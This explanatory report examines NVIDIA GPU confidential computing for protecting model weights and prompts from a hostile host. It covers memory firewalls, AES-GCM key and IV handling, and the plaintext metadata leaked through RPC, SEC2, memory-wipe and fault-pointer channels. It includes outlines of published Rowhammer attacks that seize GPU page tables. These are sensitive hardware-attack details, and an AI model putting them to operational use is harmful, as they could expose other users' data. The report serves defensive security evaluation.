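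A better argument is that the wires between the processor and HBM never leave the package, so a technician can't clip a recording device onto them as he might on a PCIe connection. An attacker would have to open the package and probe it while the GPU was running, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks, so a customer who fears them can rely only on their difficulty, not on a promise from NVIDIA.

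### What happens if the firewall fails

Jain and colleagues argue that physical probing or bypassing the firmware would expose the weights in plaintext, even on a GPU in confidential mode. They don't demonstrate either attack on a GPU in that mode. The physical attack they cite, Hermes, reconstructed a neural network from its PCIe traffic, which confidential mode now encrypts.

Their reasoning still holds, especially for weights. The weights of a deployed model stay unchanged in GPU memory for long periods, while a prompt is there only briefly, so an attacker who can read only a fragment of the weights at a time can return for the rest. A flaw in the firewall, or in the firmware that sets it up, could also expose every model on every GPU with that release.

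Encrypting GPU memory would defeat a probe on the memory wires, but it might do nothing against a hole in the firewall, because a memory controller that decrypts data for every request would also decrypt it for an intruder's request. A CPU avoids this problem by using a separate key for each CVM. GPU memory encryption would need keys similarly tied to the data's owner to be a real second barrier.

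In the meantime, Jain and colleagues offer a software defense called CloakLM. Serving programs normally store weights in large contiguous blocks and read them in a predictable order, which makes a raw copy of the memory easy to interpret. CloakLM shuffles the weights within and between layers and scatters them across physical memory, while the serving program can still read them in order. It runs at close to normal speed.

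CloakLM's stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". Its threat model excludes attackers who fully control the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, and those who can read the table that maps the scattered pieces. The company in the example treats its host as hostile, so it could use CloakLM only as a supplement to confidential mode. CloakLM also hides the arrangement of the weights and does not protect prompts.

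### The RTX PRO 6000 and memory outside the package

Location doesn't protect the RTX PRO 6000's memory in the same way. Its 96 GB of GDDR7 memory is in separate chips mounted on the circuit board around the GPU. Someone with laboratory equipment could reach the wires that run across the board to those chips without opening the GPU's package. That is presumably why NVIDIA encrypts this traffic and emphasizes the encryption in the release notes.

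Someone who records the traffic on those wires should therefore get only ciphertext. The single line in NVIDIA's release notes doesn't specify, among other things, which cipher the card uses or whether the GPU detects encrypted data that someone has altered or replaced with an older copy. Encryption alone doesn't prevent such changes, which also matters in attacks on a CPU's memory bus. The protection described in that line is for traffic between two chips, so it may not help if the firewall lets in a request through the GPU itself. A company that chooses this card should ask NVIDIA about these points, especially if it doesn't trust the people with physical access to the server.

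### Flipping bits with Rowhammer

A firewall can only block requests, and the Rowhammer attack changes memory without sending a request for it. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. Repeatedly opening one row drains charge from the rows next to it until a bit flips. The chips counter this by refreshing every row at short intervals (32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the generation before GDDR7) and by giving extra refreshes to the neighbours of busy rows. Attackers get around the extra refreshes by opening many decoy rows, which draw them away from the rows under attack.

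Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used Rowhammer to take over a GPU. Their target was the page tables, which record where each program's data lies in physical memory and so keep programs apart. The attack needs only an ordinary program running on the GPU:

1. The program finds a row in which hammering flips a usable bit.
2. It fills and frees memory until the driver places one of the program's own page tables in that row.
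3. It hammers the neighbouring rows. The flipped bit changes an entry in the table so that it points to a different page of memory.
4. It arranges for the driver to put another of its page tables on that page. The program can now edit its own page table, and through it read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

On an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6, the researchers stole cryptographic keys and a language model's weights from other programs. They cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to zero by altering one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library. They also took control of the host by corrupting data that the GPU driver trusts. The whole compromise takes under 20 seconds, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

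The researchers had switched off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair memory errors. NVIDIA had recommended ECC as a defence in July 2025, in a notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). On these cards, ECC corrects one flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two. If three flip, it may change the block to another wrong value without reporting an error. Earlier attacks caused so few flips that two or three almost never fell in the same block.

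In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused far more bit flips than the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU by hammering memory much harder. They found that the GPU merges repeated requests from one group of threads into a single access, so they spread the requests over several groups. They also found that the memory performs its extra refreshes only about once every 72 refresh intervals, and timed their hammering to exploit the gaps. With ECC off, they caused between 72,768 flips per gigabyte on an RTX A4000 and 377,552 on an RTX A5000. The first attack had caused 16 on an RTX A6000.

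They then switched ECC on, which they could do only on the A6000. Hammering each of four memory banks for a day produced 94 errors that ECC could detect but not repair, and one that it got wrong without reporting an error. The unreported error was enough to take over the host. So were some of the detected ones, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop a program after such an error, and the program can use the corrupted data until then. The attack using detected errors worked only on hosts that had switched off the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of the server's memory a device can reach. Finding suitable bits took four days, and taking over the GPU's memory then took less than two minutes.

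Neither paper shows a break of confidential mode. GPUThor caused bit flips on four cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. All four use GDDR6 and belong to the Ampere generation, which came before the first GPUs with full confidential computing. GPUThor found no flips on the other cards it tested, including the L4, the L40 and the A30, which has an early form of HBM. It tested one gigabyte on each, though, and notes that a more sophisticated pattern might still succeed. GPUBreach lists the effect of confidential mode on its attack as unknown and states that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM. GPUThor, which came later, doesn't demonstrate it either. However, NVIDIA's notice includes Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect.

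An attacker would also have to run a program on the confidential GPU, which the host can't easily do. In the single-GPU mode, one CVM has the whole GPU, and commands to it need session keys that the host doesn't have. The August 2025 release also lacked support for MPS, the NVIDIA service that lets several programs share a GPU at once. The company's users send text, not GPU programs. The danger is greater if the company runs GPU code from its customers or from a supplier it hasn't checked, because that code starts inside the firewall.

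Memory encryption would be only a partial defence. With some ciphers, one flipped bit in the ciphertext scrambles a whole block when the GPU decrypts it, so an attacker could damage a page table but would have little control over the result. Other ciphers carry the flip through to the same bit of the plaintext. GPUBreach instead recommends storing authentication codes with the page tables. These are short cryptographic checks that would expose any change.

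Until GPUs have something like this, a company that must run other people's GPU code can keep ECC on and watch the error counts. A sudden rise in corrected errors may mean that someone is hammering the memory. But Lin and colleagues warn in the GPUThor paper that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that silent errors, which are the most useful to an attacker, don't cause the GPU to replace faulty rows.

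## Checking the encryption of data between CPU and GPU

Prompts, answers and weights cross PCIe to and from the GPU, and they wait in a staging buffer that the host can read and overwrite. The firewall around GPU memory doesn't protect the PCIe link or the buffer, so the data has to be encrypted. NVIDIA uses AES-GCM, a standard method that hides a message and reveals any change to it. Cryptographers have studied AES-GCM for about twenty years and trust it when the implementer follows its rules. A buyer therefore needs to know whether NVIDIA follows them and whether it encrypts everything that crosses PCIe.

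### The route of one prompt

Suppose a user sends the company a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model works with. At four bytes per token, that makes 4,000 bytes. Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*, describe how such data travels between a CVM and an H100. Applied to the prompt, the route looks like this:

1. The prompt reaches the CVM over the user's TLS connection. The serving software decrypts it, converts it to tokens and keeps them in private memory.
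2. The software calls a copy function in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. The CUDA library detects confidential mode and has OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, encrypt the tokens. OpenSSL writes the ciphertext straight into the staging buffer, so the plaintext never lies there.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext and a short check value called a tag. If the tag is right, the engine decrypts the tokens into the compute protected region.
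4. The model produces its answer one token at a time. After each step, a copy engine encrypts the new token and writes it to the staging buffer, and the CUDA library decrypts it in private memory.
5. The serving software turns the tokens back into text and sends them to the user over TLS.

A 300-token answer can thus cross PCIe as 300 small messages, which the host can count and time even though it can't read them.

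The CPU's half of this route is fairly well established. Tan and colleagues built a working system that replaced the OpenSSL functions CUDA calls. On a newer B200, Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from GPU to CPU while recording every call to OpenSSL's decryption function. They counted 17,505 calls covering 8.44 GiB. The close match is good evidence that CUDA decrypts whatever it copies in that direction, and therefore that the GPU encrypted it. But a count of calls can't show whether the encryption follows the rules of AES-GCM, the most important of which concerns the initialization vector.

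### Keys, vectors and tags

Each AES-GCM message involves four items:

| Item | Size | Can the host see it? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 256 bits | No | Secret shared by CVM and GPU |
| Initialization vector (IV) | 96 bits | It may, without harm | Makes the encryption of each message different |
| Ciphertext | Same as the message | Yes | The hidden message |
| Authentication tag | Normally 128 bits | Yes | Exposes changes to the ciphertext |

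To encrypt a message, AES combines the key, the IV and a block number into 128 unpredictable bits. It repeats this with successive block numbers until it has a keystream as long as the message. The 4,000-byte prompt takes 250 blocks. The sender then combines the keystream with the message by XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The receiver generates the same keystream and applies XOR again, which restores the message.

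The sender computes the tag from the key, the IV and the ciphertext. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result differs. The AES-GCM tag can also cover unencrypted data, such as a message header, so that the host can read that data but can't change it without the receiver detecting it.

Without the tag, the host could make precise changes to messages it can't read. In standard text encoding, the letter Y is 01011001 and N is 01001110. Their XOR is 00010111, which has a 1 in each of the four places where they differ. If the host knows that an encrypted answer begins with Y, it can XOR the first byte of the ciphertext with 00010111, and the receiver will decrypt an N. The tag prevents this attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that changes to encrypted traffic would be very unlikely to have a predictable effect, which is too optimistic for this cipher.

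### What happens when a vector repeats

If the sender uses one IV for two messages under the same key, both get the same keystream. Call the messages P₁ and P₂, the ciphertexts C₁ and C₂, and the keystream K:

C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ K ⊕ P₂ ⊕ K = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The keystream cancels out, because anything XORed with itself is zero. The host can therefore compute the XOR of the two plaintexts without knowing the key. With a single letter and a keystream byte of 10110100, it looks like this:

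| | Message 1 | Message 2 | XOR of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 01011001 (Y) | 01001110 (N) | 00010111 |
| Ciphertext | 11101101 | 11111010 | 00010111 |

A host that knows message 1 can now read message 2. It might know message 1 because it signed up as a customer and sent that prompt itself, or because the message contained weights that anyone can download. Even if it knows neither message, it can often work out both when they contain human language, because language is predictable. A repeated IV also lets the host solve for a secret value used to compute the tags, and then alter later messages without detection.

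This can become a practical danger when engineers try to speed up the encryption. Tan and colleagues found that confidential mode cut the speed of large copies to an H100 from 55.31 GB/s to 5.83 GB/s, because the CPU couldn't encrypt any faster. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s on their B200 server, where only about one CPU core at a time encrypts for each GPU. Ordinary prompts and answers are too small for the slowdown to matter much. But if a model doesn't fit in GPU memory, the GPU has to fetch some of the weights from the CVM repeatedly. Tan and colleagues saw tokens per second fall by up to 88.2% with a 66-billion-parameter model that needed about 132 GB on an 80 GB GPU.

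Their remedy, PipeLLM, predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it in advance with the IV it expects to be current by then. This kept the loss below 19.6% across the models they tested. When a prediction is wrong, PipeLLM discards the ciphertext and may have to encrypt different data with the same IV. If the host saw both ciphertexts, it could use the XOR trick. PipeLLM therefore keeps each ciphertext in the CVM's private memory and moves it to the staging buffer only after the program has requested that data. If the predicted IV is too high, PipeLLM sends one-byte dummy messages until the counter catches up. A company that installs similar software should check that it also keeps discarded ciphertext where the host can't read it.

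### Replaying an old message

NVIDIA uses a counter to avoid repeating IVs. The CVM and the GPU establish a shared starting value when the session begins, and each adds 1 after every transfer. They keep a separate count for each direction. Adding 1 is a simplification, because the real counter uses a different number code.

The same counters defeat replay, in which the host records a valid encrypted message and delivers it again later. Suppose the prompt above was message 7:

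| Event | GPU's counter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Message 7 arrives | 7 | The tag matches. The GPU accepts the message and moves its counter to 8. |
| The host delivers message 7 again | 8 | The GPU checks the tag with IV 8. It doesn't match, so the GPU rejects the message. |
| The host holds back message 8 and delivers message 9 | 8 | The GPU again uses IV 8, and the tag check fails. |

The host can't get around this by labeling the old message "8". According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the receiver ignores any IV from the sender and uses its own. Tan and colleagues found that the IV doesn't cross PCIe at all. The host also can't replay a recording from an earlier session, because the CVM and the GPU negotiate new keys for each session.

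A host can still discard the last message in a sequence without causing a failed check, because no later message arrives to reveal the gap. Gu and colleagues report that each channel, a separate queue of work for one of the GPU's units, has its own pair of counters. Such counters fix the order of messages within a channel but not between channels, so a host could delay one channel while another continues. The software needs other signals to synchronize its channels, and those signals need protection too.

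### Running out of vectors and replacing keys

A 96-bit counter has about 8 × 10²⁸ values, enough for a million messages a second over a quadrillion years. The usable range may be shorter, because systems that use a counter for their IVs often reserve some bits to identify the sender. NVIDIA (2024) warned in its release notes for the first full version that transfers would fail once the IVs ran out and that the customer would have to restart the CVM. Transfers should fail at that point, because restarting the counter from zero under the same key would repeat every IV.

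The same release couldn't replace its session keys while the CVM was running. NVIDIA noted that a sophisticated attacker could collect ciphertext and try to break it, and advised customers to restart their CVMs to get new keys. By August 2025, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's software replaced keys automatically. But in its release notes from the same month, NVIDIA said that key replacement did not yet work on a single B200. A company renting one should ask whether the installed driver version now supports key replacement.

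The amount of ciphertext alone poses little risk. A key that encrypted 10 GB every second for a year would process about 2 × 10¹⁶ blocks. By the standard formula for this kind of encryption, an attacker who recorded all of it would have an advantage of less than one in a million at telling the ciphertext from random bits, and even telling them apart would fall far short of reading the data. Theft is a better reason to replace keys, because someone who steals a key that has been in use for a year can decrypt a year of recorded traffic.

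### The 44 session keys

Gu and colleagues found that the driver and an H100 derive 44 session keys from the master secret they agree on at start-up:

| GPU unit | Keys | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Two for management requests and replies, two for memory transfers, two for reports of memory faults |
| SEC2 | 6 | An encryption key and a signing key for each of three users: ordinary programs, kernel drivers and memory wiping |
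| Copy engines | 32 | Eight engines × two directions × two privilege levels |

The two privilege levels are user mode, for ordinary programs such as the company's serving software, and kernel mode, which is reserved for the operating system and its drivers. The signing keys are for HMAC, a method that lets the recipient detect changes to a message but doesn't hide its contents. All six SEC2 keys protect messages sent to SEC2 and not its replies, because SEC2 can't encrypt.

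With a separate key for each direction, both counters can use the same values without repeating an IV under either key. Separate keys also stop the host from sending the GPU's own messages back to it as if they came from the CVM, because the tags would fail verification.

Separating keys by engine and privilege level limits the damage if one leaks. If a bug in the serving software revealed a user-mode key for copying data to the GPU, the host could decrypt everything it had recorded under that key, which might include prompts and weights. The host still couldn't read the answers, which the GPU encrypts with a different key, or forge the kernel driver's commands, some of which change the GPU's page tables.

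NVIDIA has separated the keys further over time. Earlier drivers signed the commands for wiping memory with SEC2's general kernel key, according to Gu and colleagues. Newer drivers have two keys just for wiping, though they don't yet seem to use the one for encryption.

Using separate keys doesn't help if an attacker gets the master secret or takes over the driver that holds it, since all 44 keys are derived from it. Channels that use the same copy engine at the same privilege level also share their keys, although each counts its own messages. Two channels that both started counting from 1 would repeat each other's IVs, so NVIDIA has to keep their ranges apart. In its 2024 release notes, NVIDIA promises "non-repeating, deterministic IVs". The kernel drivers are open source, so an auditor can check how they choose the IVs for their own channels, but the CUDA library, which handles prompts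 and weights, is closed source.

### Six paths between CVM and GPU

By following these keys through the drivers, Gu and colleagues identified six paths for data between the CVM and the GPU. They rated each for confidentiality and integrity:

| Path | GPU units | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote procedure calls (RPCs), the driver's management requests and the replies | GSP | Confirmed leak | Possible weakness, low risk |
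| Memory transfers through the GSP | GSP | Possible leak, low risk | No problem found |
| Memory fault reports | GSP | Possible leak, low risk | No problem found |
| Unified memory | SEC2, copy engines | Confirmed leak | Possible weakness, low risk |
| Memory wiping | SEC2 | Confirmed leak | Possible weakness, low risk |
| CUDA | SEC2, copy engines | Unknown | Unknown |

Gu and colleagues found no prompts, answers or weights in plaintext on any path they could examine. The leaks they did confirm are in RPC headers, in fields of SEC2's command queue, and in the commands and completion signals for memory wiping. The low-risk leaks are the duration of GSP transfers and a pointer that moves when a fault occurs.

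The last row matters most to the company, because prompts, answers and weights normally travel through CUDA. Unified memory is also used for ordinary work, and because its driver is open source, it is where people outside NVIDIA can best see how a protected path works.

### How unified memory starts and runs

Unified memory gives a program one set of addresses for data in both CPU and GPU memory. A driver moves pages of data between the two as the program needs them. If the company's model were slightly too large for its GPU, unified memory could keep the overflow in the CVM and fetch it on demand.

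In confidential mode, the driver encrypts these pages and sends them through the staging buffer without any change to the program. The CPU encrypts in software, while the GPU uses dedicated hardware, according to a reply in the forum thread *UVM in confidential computing mode*. Some older programs have problems because they use pinned memory, which a GPU normally reads directly but can't in a CVM. NVIDIA recommends unified memory instead in its 2024 release notes.

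The driver also has to tell the GPU what to do with each page. Outside confidential mode, it writes a list of commands in memory that both can access, adds the list's address to a queue, and advances a pointer to show that the queue has grown. The last command changes a semaphore, a value in memory that signals to the driver that the work is done. A hostile host could edit any of these.

NVIDIA keeps the queues and pointers inside the compute protected region. The driver can't write there directly, so it needs a protected channel to set up the others, and SEC2 provides it. The driver sends SEC2 a series of fixed commands signed with an HMAC key, which NVIDIA leaves unencrypted because they contain no secrets. SEC2 checks the signatures and then creates 16 pairs of channels in protected memory, enough for 16 jobs at once.

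Each pair consists of a launch channel, which starts jobs, and a confirmation channel, which resets the launch channel after each job. The launch channel alternates between two steps. The "decrypt" step never changes, and SEC2 installs it at start-up. The "run" step is different for every job. Suppose the driver needs to update the page tables for some addresses:

1. The driver picks a pair and encrypts the list of page-table commands with the launch channel's key. It puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer.
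2. It writes a run step for this job, encrypts that too, and puts it beside the list.
3. The launch channel carries out its decrypt step, which brings the run step into protected memory.
4. The run step decrypts the command list into protected memory, sets up a queue for it, and starts it on another copy engine.
5. The run step advances the confirmation channel by one place. The confirmation channel then advances the launch channel by two, which brings it back to its decrypt step.
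6. The channels and the copy engine write encrypted semaphores to the staging buffer. The driver decrypts them to learn that the job is finished.

The host can't supply its own commands because it can't change the decrypt step, which lies behind the firewall, or produce a valid run step or command list without the key. The exposed part is SEC2's own start-up queue, which stays in the staging buffer. A host could point the queue at a false list of commands, but SEC2 should reject the list because the signatures would be wrong. Gu and colleagues reconstructed this process by adding recording code to the open drivers, but they could only infer what SEC2 does inside the GPU.

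### What is known about CUDA

CUDA's driver for user programs is closed-source and does most of its work without calling the open kernel drivers. Gu and colleagues wrote a small program that reserved GPU memory, copied data to it and started a computation, and they recorded CUDA's calls to OpenSSL and the kernel drivers. CUDA obtained user-mode keys for both SEC2 and the copy engines, so it can protect data on both routes, but the keys alone don't show which data takes which route.

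CUDA sends five kinds of data that need protection. For most of them, the researchers could only reason about what a secure design would do:

| Data | Contents | Likely protection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data | Prompts, answers, weights | Encrypted with copy-engine keys | Observed on the CPU side |
| Program code | The instructions that the GPU runs | Same route as user data | Inferred |
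| Arguments | Sizes, addresses and other values for one run | Encrypted by CUDA; fetched and checked by a unit such as SEC2 | Inferred |
| Launch settings | How many threads to start, how much memory they need, where the code lies | Same as arguments | Inferred |
| Command queues | Lists of work, pointers, semaphores | Kept in protected memory, or encrypted in the staging buffer | Inferred |

The first row covers the company's main secrets, and the evidence for it is good. The small items lower down also matter. Arguments and launch settings often depend on prompt length and on how many users' requests the GPU is processing together. If they crossed in plaintext, the host could follow the service's activity closely without decrypting any prompts. If the host could alter the queues, it might make the GPU skip or repeat part of a computation.

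Asad and Grunseid describe a different route for these launches. On their B200, starting a GPU program took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. They attribute the difference to an encrypted RPC to the GSP for every launch, and they saw CUDA make calls to the kernel driver that fit this explanation. Gu and colleagues instead expect launches to go through SEC2 or through launch channels like those of unified memory, and report that CUDA rarely calls the kernel driver. Both groups may be right about their own machines, since they used different GPUs and driver versions, but neither group establishes what the host can see. The extra 12 microseconds show that a launch involves more work in confidential mode, but encryption is only one possible reason.

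A direct test would be to start programs with distinctive arguments, then search the staging buffer from the host for those arguments. Finding any would prove a leak, but finding none would only suggest that there isn't one, since the arguments might cross in a form that the search missed.

NVIDIA could answer the question more easily than anyone. In the forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, a developer asked how the copy engines and SEC2 divide the work of encryption. The person who replied said these were internal names and "we do not document these further", but offered to look into adding details for anyone who needed them. A company about to load valuable weights has good reason to take up that offer and ask how CUDA protects arguments, launch settings and queues.

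## Finding what RPC messages and command queues leave readable

The leaks that Gu and colleagues confirmed are in the messages that manage the GPU. The driver sends most of its management requests to the GSP as remote procedure calls (RPCs). NVIDIA encrypts the contents of these messages but leaves the bookkeeping data around them in plaintext, in memory that the host can read and change.

### The shared memory for RPCs

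At start-up, the driver sets aside a region of shared memory with three parts. A command queue holds the driver's requests, a status queue holds the GSP's results and its notices of GPU events, and an address table gives the locations of both queues. The GPU needs the table because the region consists of 4,096-byte pages that may be scattered across the server's memory.

The table has 129 entries, one for each page of the region:

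| Number of entries | Page they point to |
|---|---|
| 1 | The address table itself |
| 1 | Header of the command queue |
| 63 | Slots for commands |
| 1 | Header of the status queue |
| 63 | Slots for results and notices |

The number follows from the memory layout in NVIDIA's open-source driver code. Each queue takes up 256 KB, or 64 pages, and the table itself takes up one more page. Some GPUs need a second pair of queues, and on those the same code would produce a table of 257 entries.

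A short message fills one slot and a longer one fills several. Each message starts with a 48-byte plaintext header, and the driver encrypts the rest with a session key reserved for RPCs. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*, the encrypted part begins with a second header, which holds the number of the requested function. The host therefore can't read the function number directly.

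The driver also encrypts the unused space at the end of the last slot to "obscure the data", according to a comment in the code. This hides the exact length of a message, so a 100-byte command and a 3,000-byte command look the same from outside.

### What each exposed field tells the host

Gu and colleagues demonstrated the exposure by reading the shared pages from the hypervisor of their test server. Slides by Gu and colleagues show the header of a queue and the header of one message:

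| Field | Value | What the host can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Write pointer | 30 | How many slots the sender has filled since the host last looked |
| Read pointer | 35 | How far the same side has read in the other queue |
| Sequence number | 2,186 | Roughly how many messages the sender has sent since start-up |
| Element count | 1 | How many slots this message fills |
| Checksum | A 32-bit number | Nothing that the host couldn't calculate itself |
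| Authentication tag | 128 random-looking bits | Nothing about the contents |

In the source code of Nova, a newer NVIDIA driver in the Linux kernel, the driver and the GSP each write only to their own queue's pages. The driver's header therefore holds two pointers, one showing how far the driver has written in the command queue and the other how far it has read in the status queue. The host can compare the two queues' headers to work out how many commands the GSP has yet to collect.

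Old messages also seem to stay in their slots until new ones overwrite them. The message in the slides was in the first slot, while the write pointer had reached 30. If the researchers recorded both at the same moment, the sender had filled 29 more slots after that message. If so, a host could read the headers of up to 63 recent messages at once, without watching the queue constantly.

The driver computes the checksum by combining the header and the ciphertext with XOR. This catches accidental damage, but it uses no key, so a host that alters a message can also correct the checksum. Only someone with the session key can produce a valid tag.

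### Recognizing the table and guessing the command

To read these fields, the host first has to find them among the CVM's pages. It can recognize the address table because the table's first entry is the address of the page the table is on. Very few other pages have this property. If memory held random data, the chance of a false match among the 16.8 million pages of a 64 GB CVM would be about one in a trillion. Once the host has the table, it can use the other 128 entries to find every header.

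Removing that first entry would barely slow the host's search for the queues. The host knows which pages the CVM has marked as shared, and it can watch which of them the GPU reads over PCIe. It would soon be able to recognize the queues by their activity.

Gu and colleagues write that an element count above one can reveal the type of RPC "with high accuracy", even though a header doesn't name the command. To study the commands, they recorded the driver's calls from inside the CVM, where the calls are still plaintext. Their log showed each command as a code number, so they extracted the codes of 1,588 commands from NVIDIA's development kit and used them to name the logged calls.

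The slot count narrows down the command because most management requests are small. One slot has 4,048 bytes after the header, enough for a few addresses and settings. If, for example, only five of the 1,588 commands ever needed three slots, a count of three would leave the host with five candidates, but a count of one would rule out very few commands.

Longer messages are even easier to pick out. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a message can fill at most 16 pages, and the sender splits anything larger. A command with 150,000 bytes of parameters would appear as three messages of 16, 16 and 5 slots, a pattern few commands would produce.

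The host can also use the order of the messages. It could run the same driver version on its own GPU, record the commands in plaintext, and note how many slots each one fills. The driver probably starts up much the same way each time, so the host could match its recording to the slot counts from the company's server. It could then easily identify a one-slot command between two recognizable long ones. Nobody has published a test of this method, but it needs no special equipment.

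### Whether the host can rearrange calls

The host can overwrite the pointers as well as read them. Gu and colleagues argue that by doing so it could reorder, repeat or drop RPCs while every payload stayed authentic. They describe no experiment in which this worked. If it did, the consequences might be serious. For example, a repeated request to free memory, though correctly encrypted, could free a block that the driver had since given to another program.

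The open-source driver code makes it possible to check this argument for the status queue. A revision with a 2023 copyright date handles each incoming message as follows:

1. It reads the element count and copies that many slots into the CVM's private memory.
2. It recomputes the checksum.
3. It compares the sequence number with the one it expects.
4. It decrypts the message and checks the tag, which also covers a second copy of the sequence number stored in the header.

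Steps 2 and 3 would not stop a determined host, which could change the sequence number and then correct the checksum. The code also doesn't compare the sequence number in step 3 with the protected copy. Step 4 is the main obstacle because the driver takes the initialization vector from its own counter, as it does for prompts, so a message decrypts correctly only in its proper place in the sequence.

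| What the host does | What happens on the status queue |
|---|---|
| Moves a pointer back to deliver a result twice | The driver skips the message because its number is old. If the host has changed the number, the tag check fails. |
| Swaps two results | The driver rejects the unexpected number. If the host has changed it, the tag check fails. |
| Skips one result | The next result fails in the same way. |
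| Changes the element count | The driver decrypts the wrong amount of data, and the tag check fails. |
| Withholds all further results | The driver waits until it gives up. |

The driver treats a failed tag as a fatal error and doesn't retry. So a host that tampers with the status queue can interrupt the company's service, but it could do that more easily by cutting the power.

Commands to the GSP matter more because they change the state of the GPU. The code that receives them is in closed firmware, but Gu and colleagues report that the GSP verifies each payload before acting on it. The GSP must also keep its counter synchronized with the driver's, or ordinary commands would fail to decrypt. A repeated or reordered command should therefore fail, unless the firmware has a bug, such as an error routine that moves the counter back.

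On this evidence, the host can stall RPCs but probably can't reorder them. Someone with an H100 could test this by swapping two queued commands and checking whether the GSP executes either one.

Plaintext fields also pose a danger that encrypting the payload can't remove. The driver has to use the element count in step 1, before it has verified anything. If the driver copied more slots than its buffer can hold, the host could corrupt the CVM's private memory. An auditor should confirm that the installed version rejects impossible counts and pointers before using them.

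### The queue that starts SEC2

SEC2 has an exposed queue of its own, which the driver uses to set up the protected launch channels for unified memory. The queue's entries, write pointer and semaphores lie in the staging buffer, unencrypted and unsigned. The command lists that the entries point to are signed but readable.

Those lists contain little of interest. A comment in *机密计算* (2024), an annotated copy of version 535 of NVIDIA's driver code, says that SEC2 accepts up to 64 steps in a signed list, but the unified-memory driver never needs more than ten. Decrypting a block of data takes ten steps, and changing a semaphore takes six. The host can tell the two apart by length and can read the memory addresses in them. But the driver uses these commands to build the same 16 pairs of channels for every customer, so they reveal nothing about the company's prompts or weights.

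The risk from tampering is harder to judge. In an earlier draft, Gu and colleagues classed an attack on this queue as denial of service and therefore out of scope. But in the 2026 version of their paper, they conclude that the exposed fields compromise confidentiality and partly undermine the integrity of execution.

Their earlier view fits the evidence on integrity better. SEC2 should reject a forged list because the host can't sign it. The host could point the queue at an old list with a valid signature, but the driver's signing function can fail with a counter overflow, which suggests that every signature includes a message count. If SEC2 checks that count, it will also reject the old list. SEC2's firmware is closed, so only NVIDIA or an experiment can confirm that it checks the count.

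### How the GPU wipes memory

When a program on the GPU frees some memory, the old contents stay there until something overwrites them. The next program to receive that memory could read a previous user's prompt. The driver prevents this by having the GPU fill freed memory with zeros. Outside confidential mode, a copy engine does the work. In confidential mode, SEC2 does it, because SEC2 can check the signatures on the commands:

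1. The driver divides a large block of freed memory into smaller pieces.
2. It writes a command to wipe each piece, signs it, and stores the signature in a separate buffer.
3. SEC2 checks the signature and overwrites the piece with zeros.
4. SEC2 changes a semaphore to tell the driver that it can reuse the space that held the signature.
5. After the last piece, SEC2 empties the GPU's caches, so that no old data remains there, and changes a second semaphore to report that the whole block is gone.

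The commands and signatures pass through the staging buffer unencrypted. A command to wipe memory must include the starting address and the size, so the host can presumably see how much memory the company's software frees, and when. The host can't redirect a command to another address, because the signature would no longer match.

The semaphores in steps 4 and 5 have no protection, because SEC2 can't encrypt and has no key for its replies. The driver code in *机密计算* likewise contains only a decryption function for SEC2. Gu and colleagues write that the reason is unclear and ask NVIDIA to explain it.

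As a result, the driver can't distinguish SEC2's report from one the host wrote. A host could report that a wipe had finished while SEC2 was still working, and the driver might then give another program memory that still holds old data. If the host could also stop the command from reaching SEC2, the data might stay there much longer. Gu and colleagues point out that the host can manipulate these semaphores, but they don't demonstrate either attack.

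Even a successful attack would not give the old data to the host, because the memory remains behind the GPU's firewall and the GPU wipes everything when it resets before the next customer uses it. Only another program in the same CVM could read the old data, which matters little if the company runs a single serving program that already handles every user's prompts. If the company also ran GPU code from its customers, one customer's program might receive memory that still contained another's data.

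NVIDIA could close this gap without redesigning SEC2. Copy engines already encrypt unified memory's semaphores and could do the same for SEC2's reports. Gu and colleagues suggest that the driver may eventually encrypt the wipe commands with the key NVIDIA has reserved for them. That would hide the commands from the host but wouldn't protect the reports.

### The fault pointer

A memory fault occurs when a program on the GPU tries to use an address it can't currently reach. The GPU records faults in a buffer inside the compute protected region. The driver can't read that buffer, so the GSP encrypts each record and copies it to the staging buffer. The GSP also advances a pointer to show the driver where the newest record ends.

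NVIDIA exposes this pointer through a BAR0 register that it originally used to count memory accesses. The register is one of the few visible in confidential mode whose purpose outsiders know. The host can't read the encrypted records, but it can count the faults by tracking the pointer. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are infrequent.

That is true if the company's model fits in GPU memory, since faults then mostly come from programming errors. But unified memory uses faults in normal operation. If the model is too large, the GPU may raise a fault whenever it needs data that is still in the CVM, and the driver responds by sending the missing pages. The pointer would then move throughout the day as users send requests.

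Even so, the host would learn little from this that it couldn't learn elsewhere, because the missing pages also pass through the staging buffer, where the host can see how much data arrives and when. The company can avoid most of this exposure by choosing a GPU with enough memory for the whole model.

### What the provider learns about the company's service

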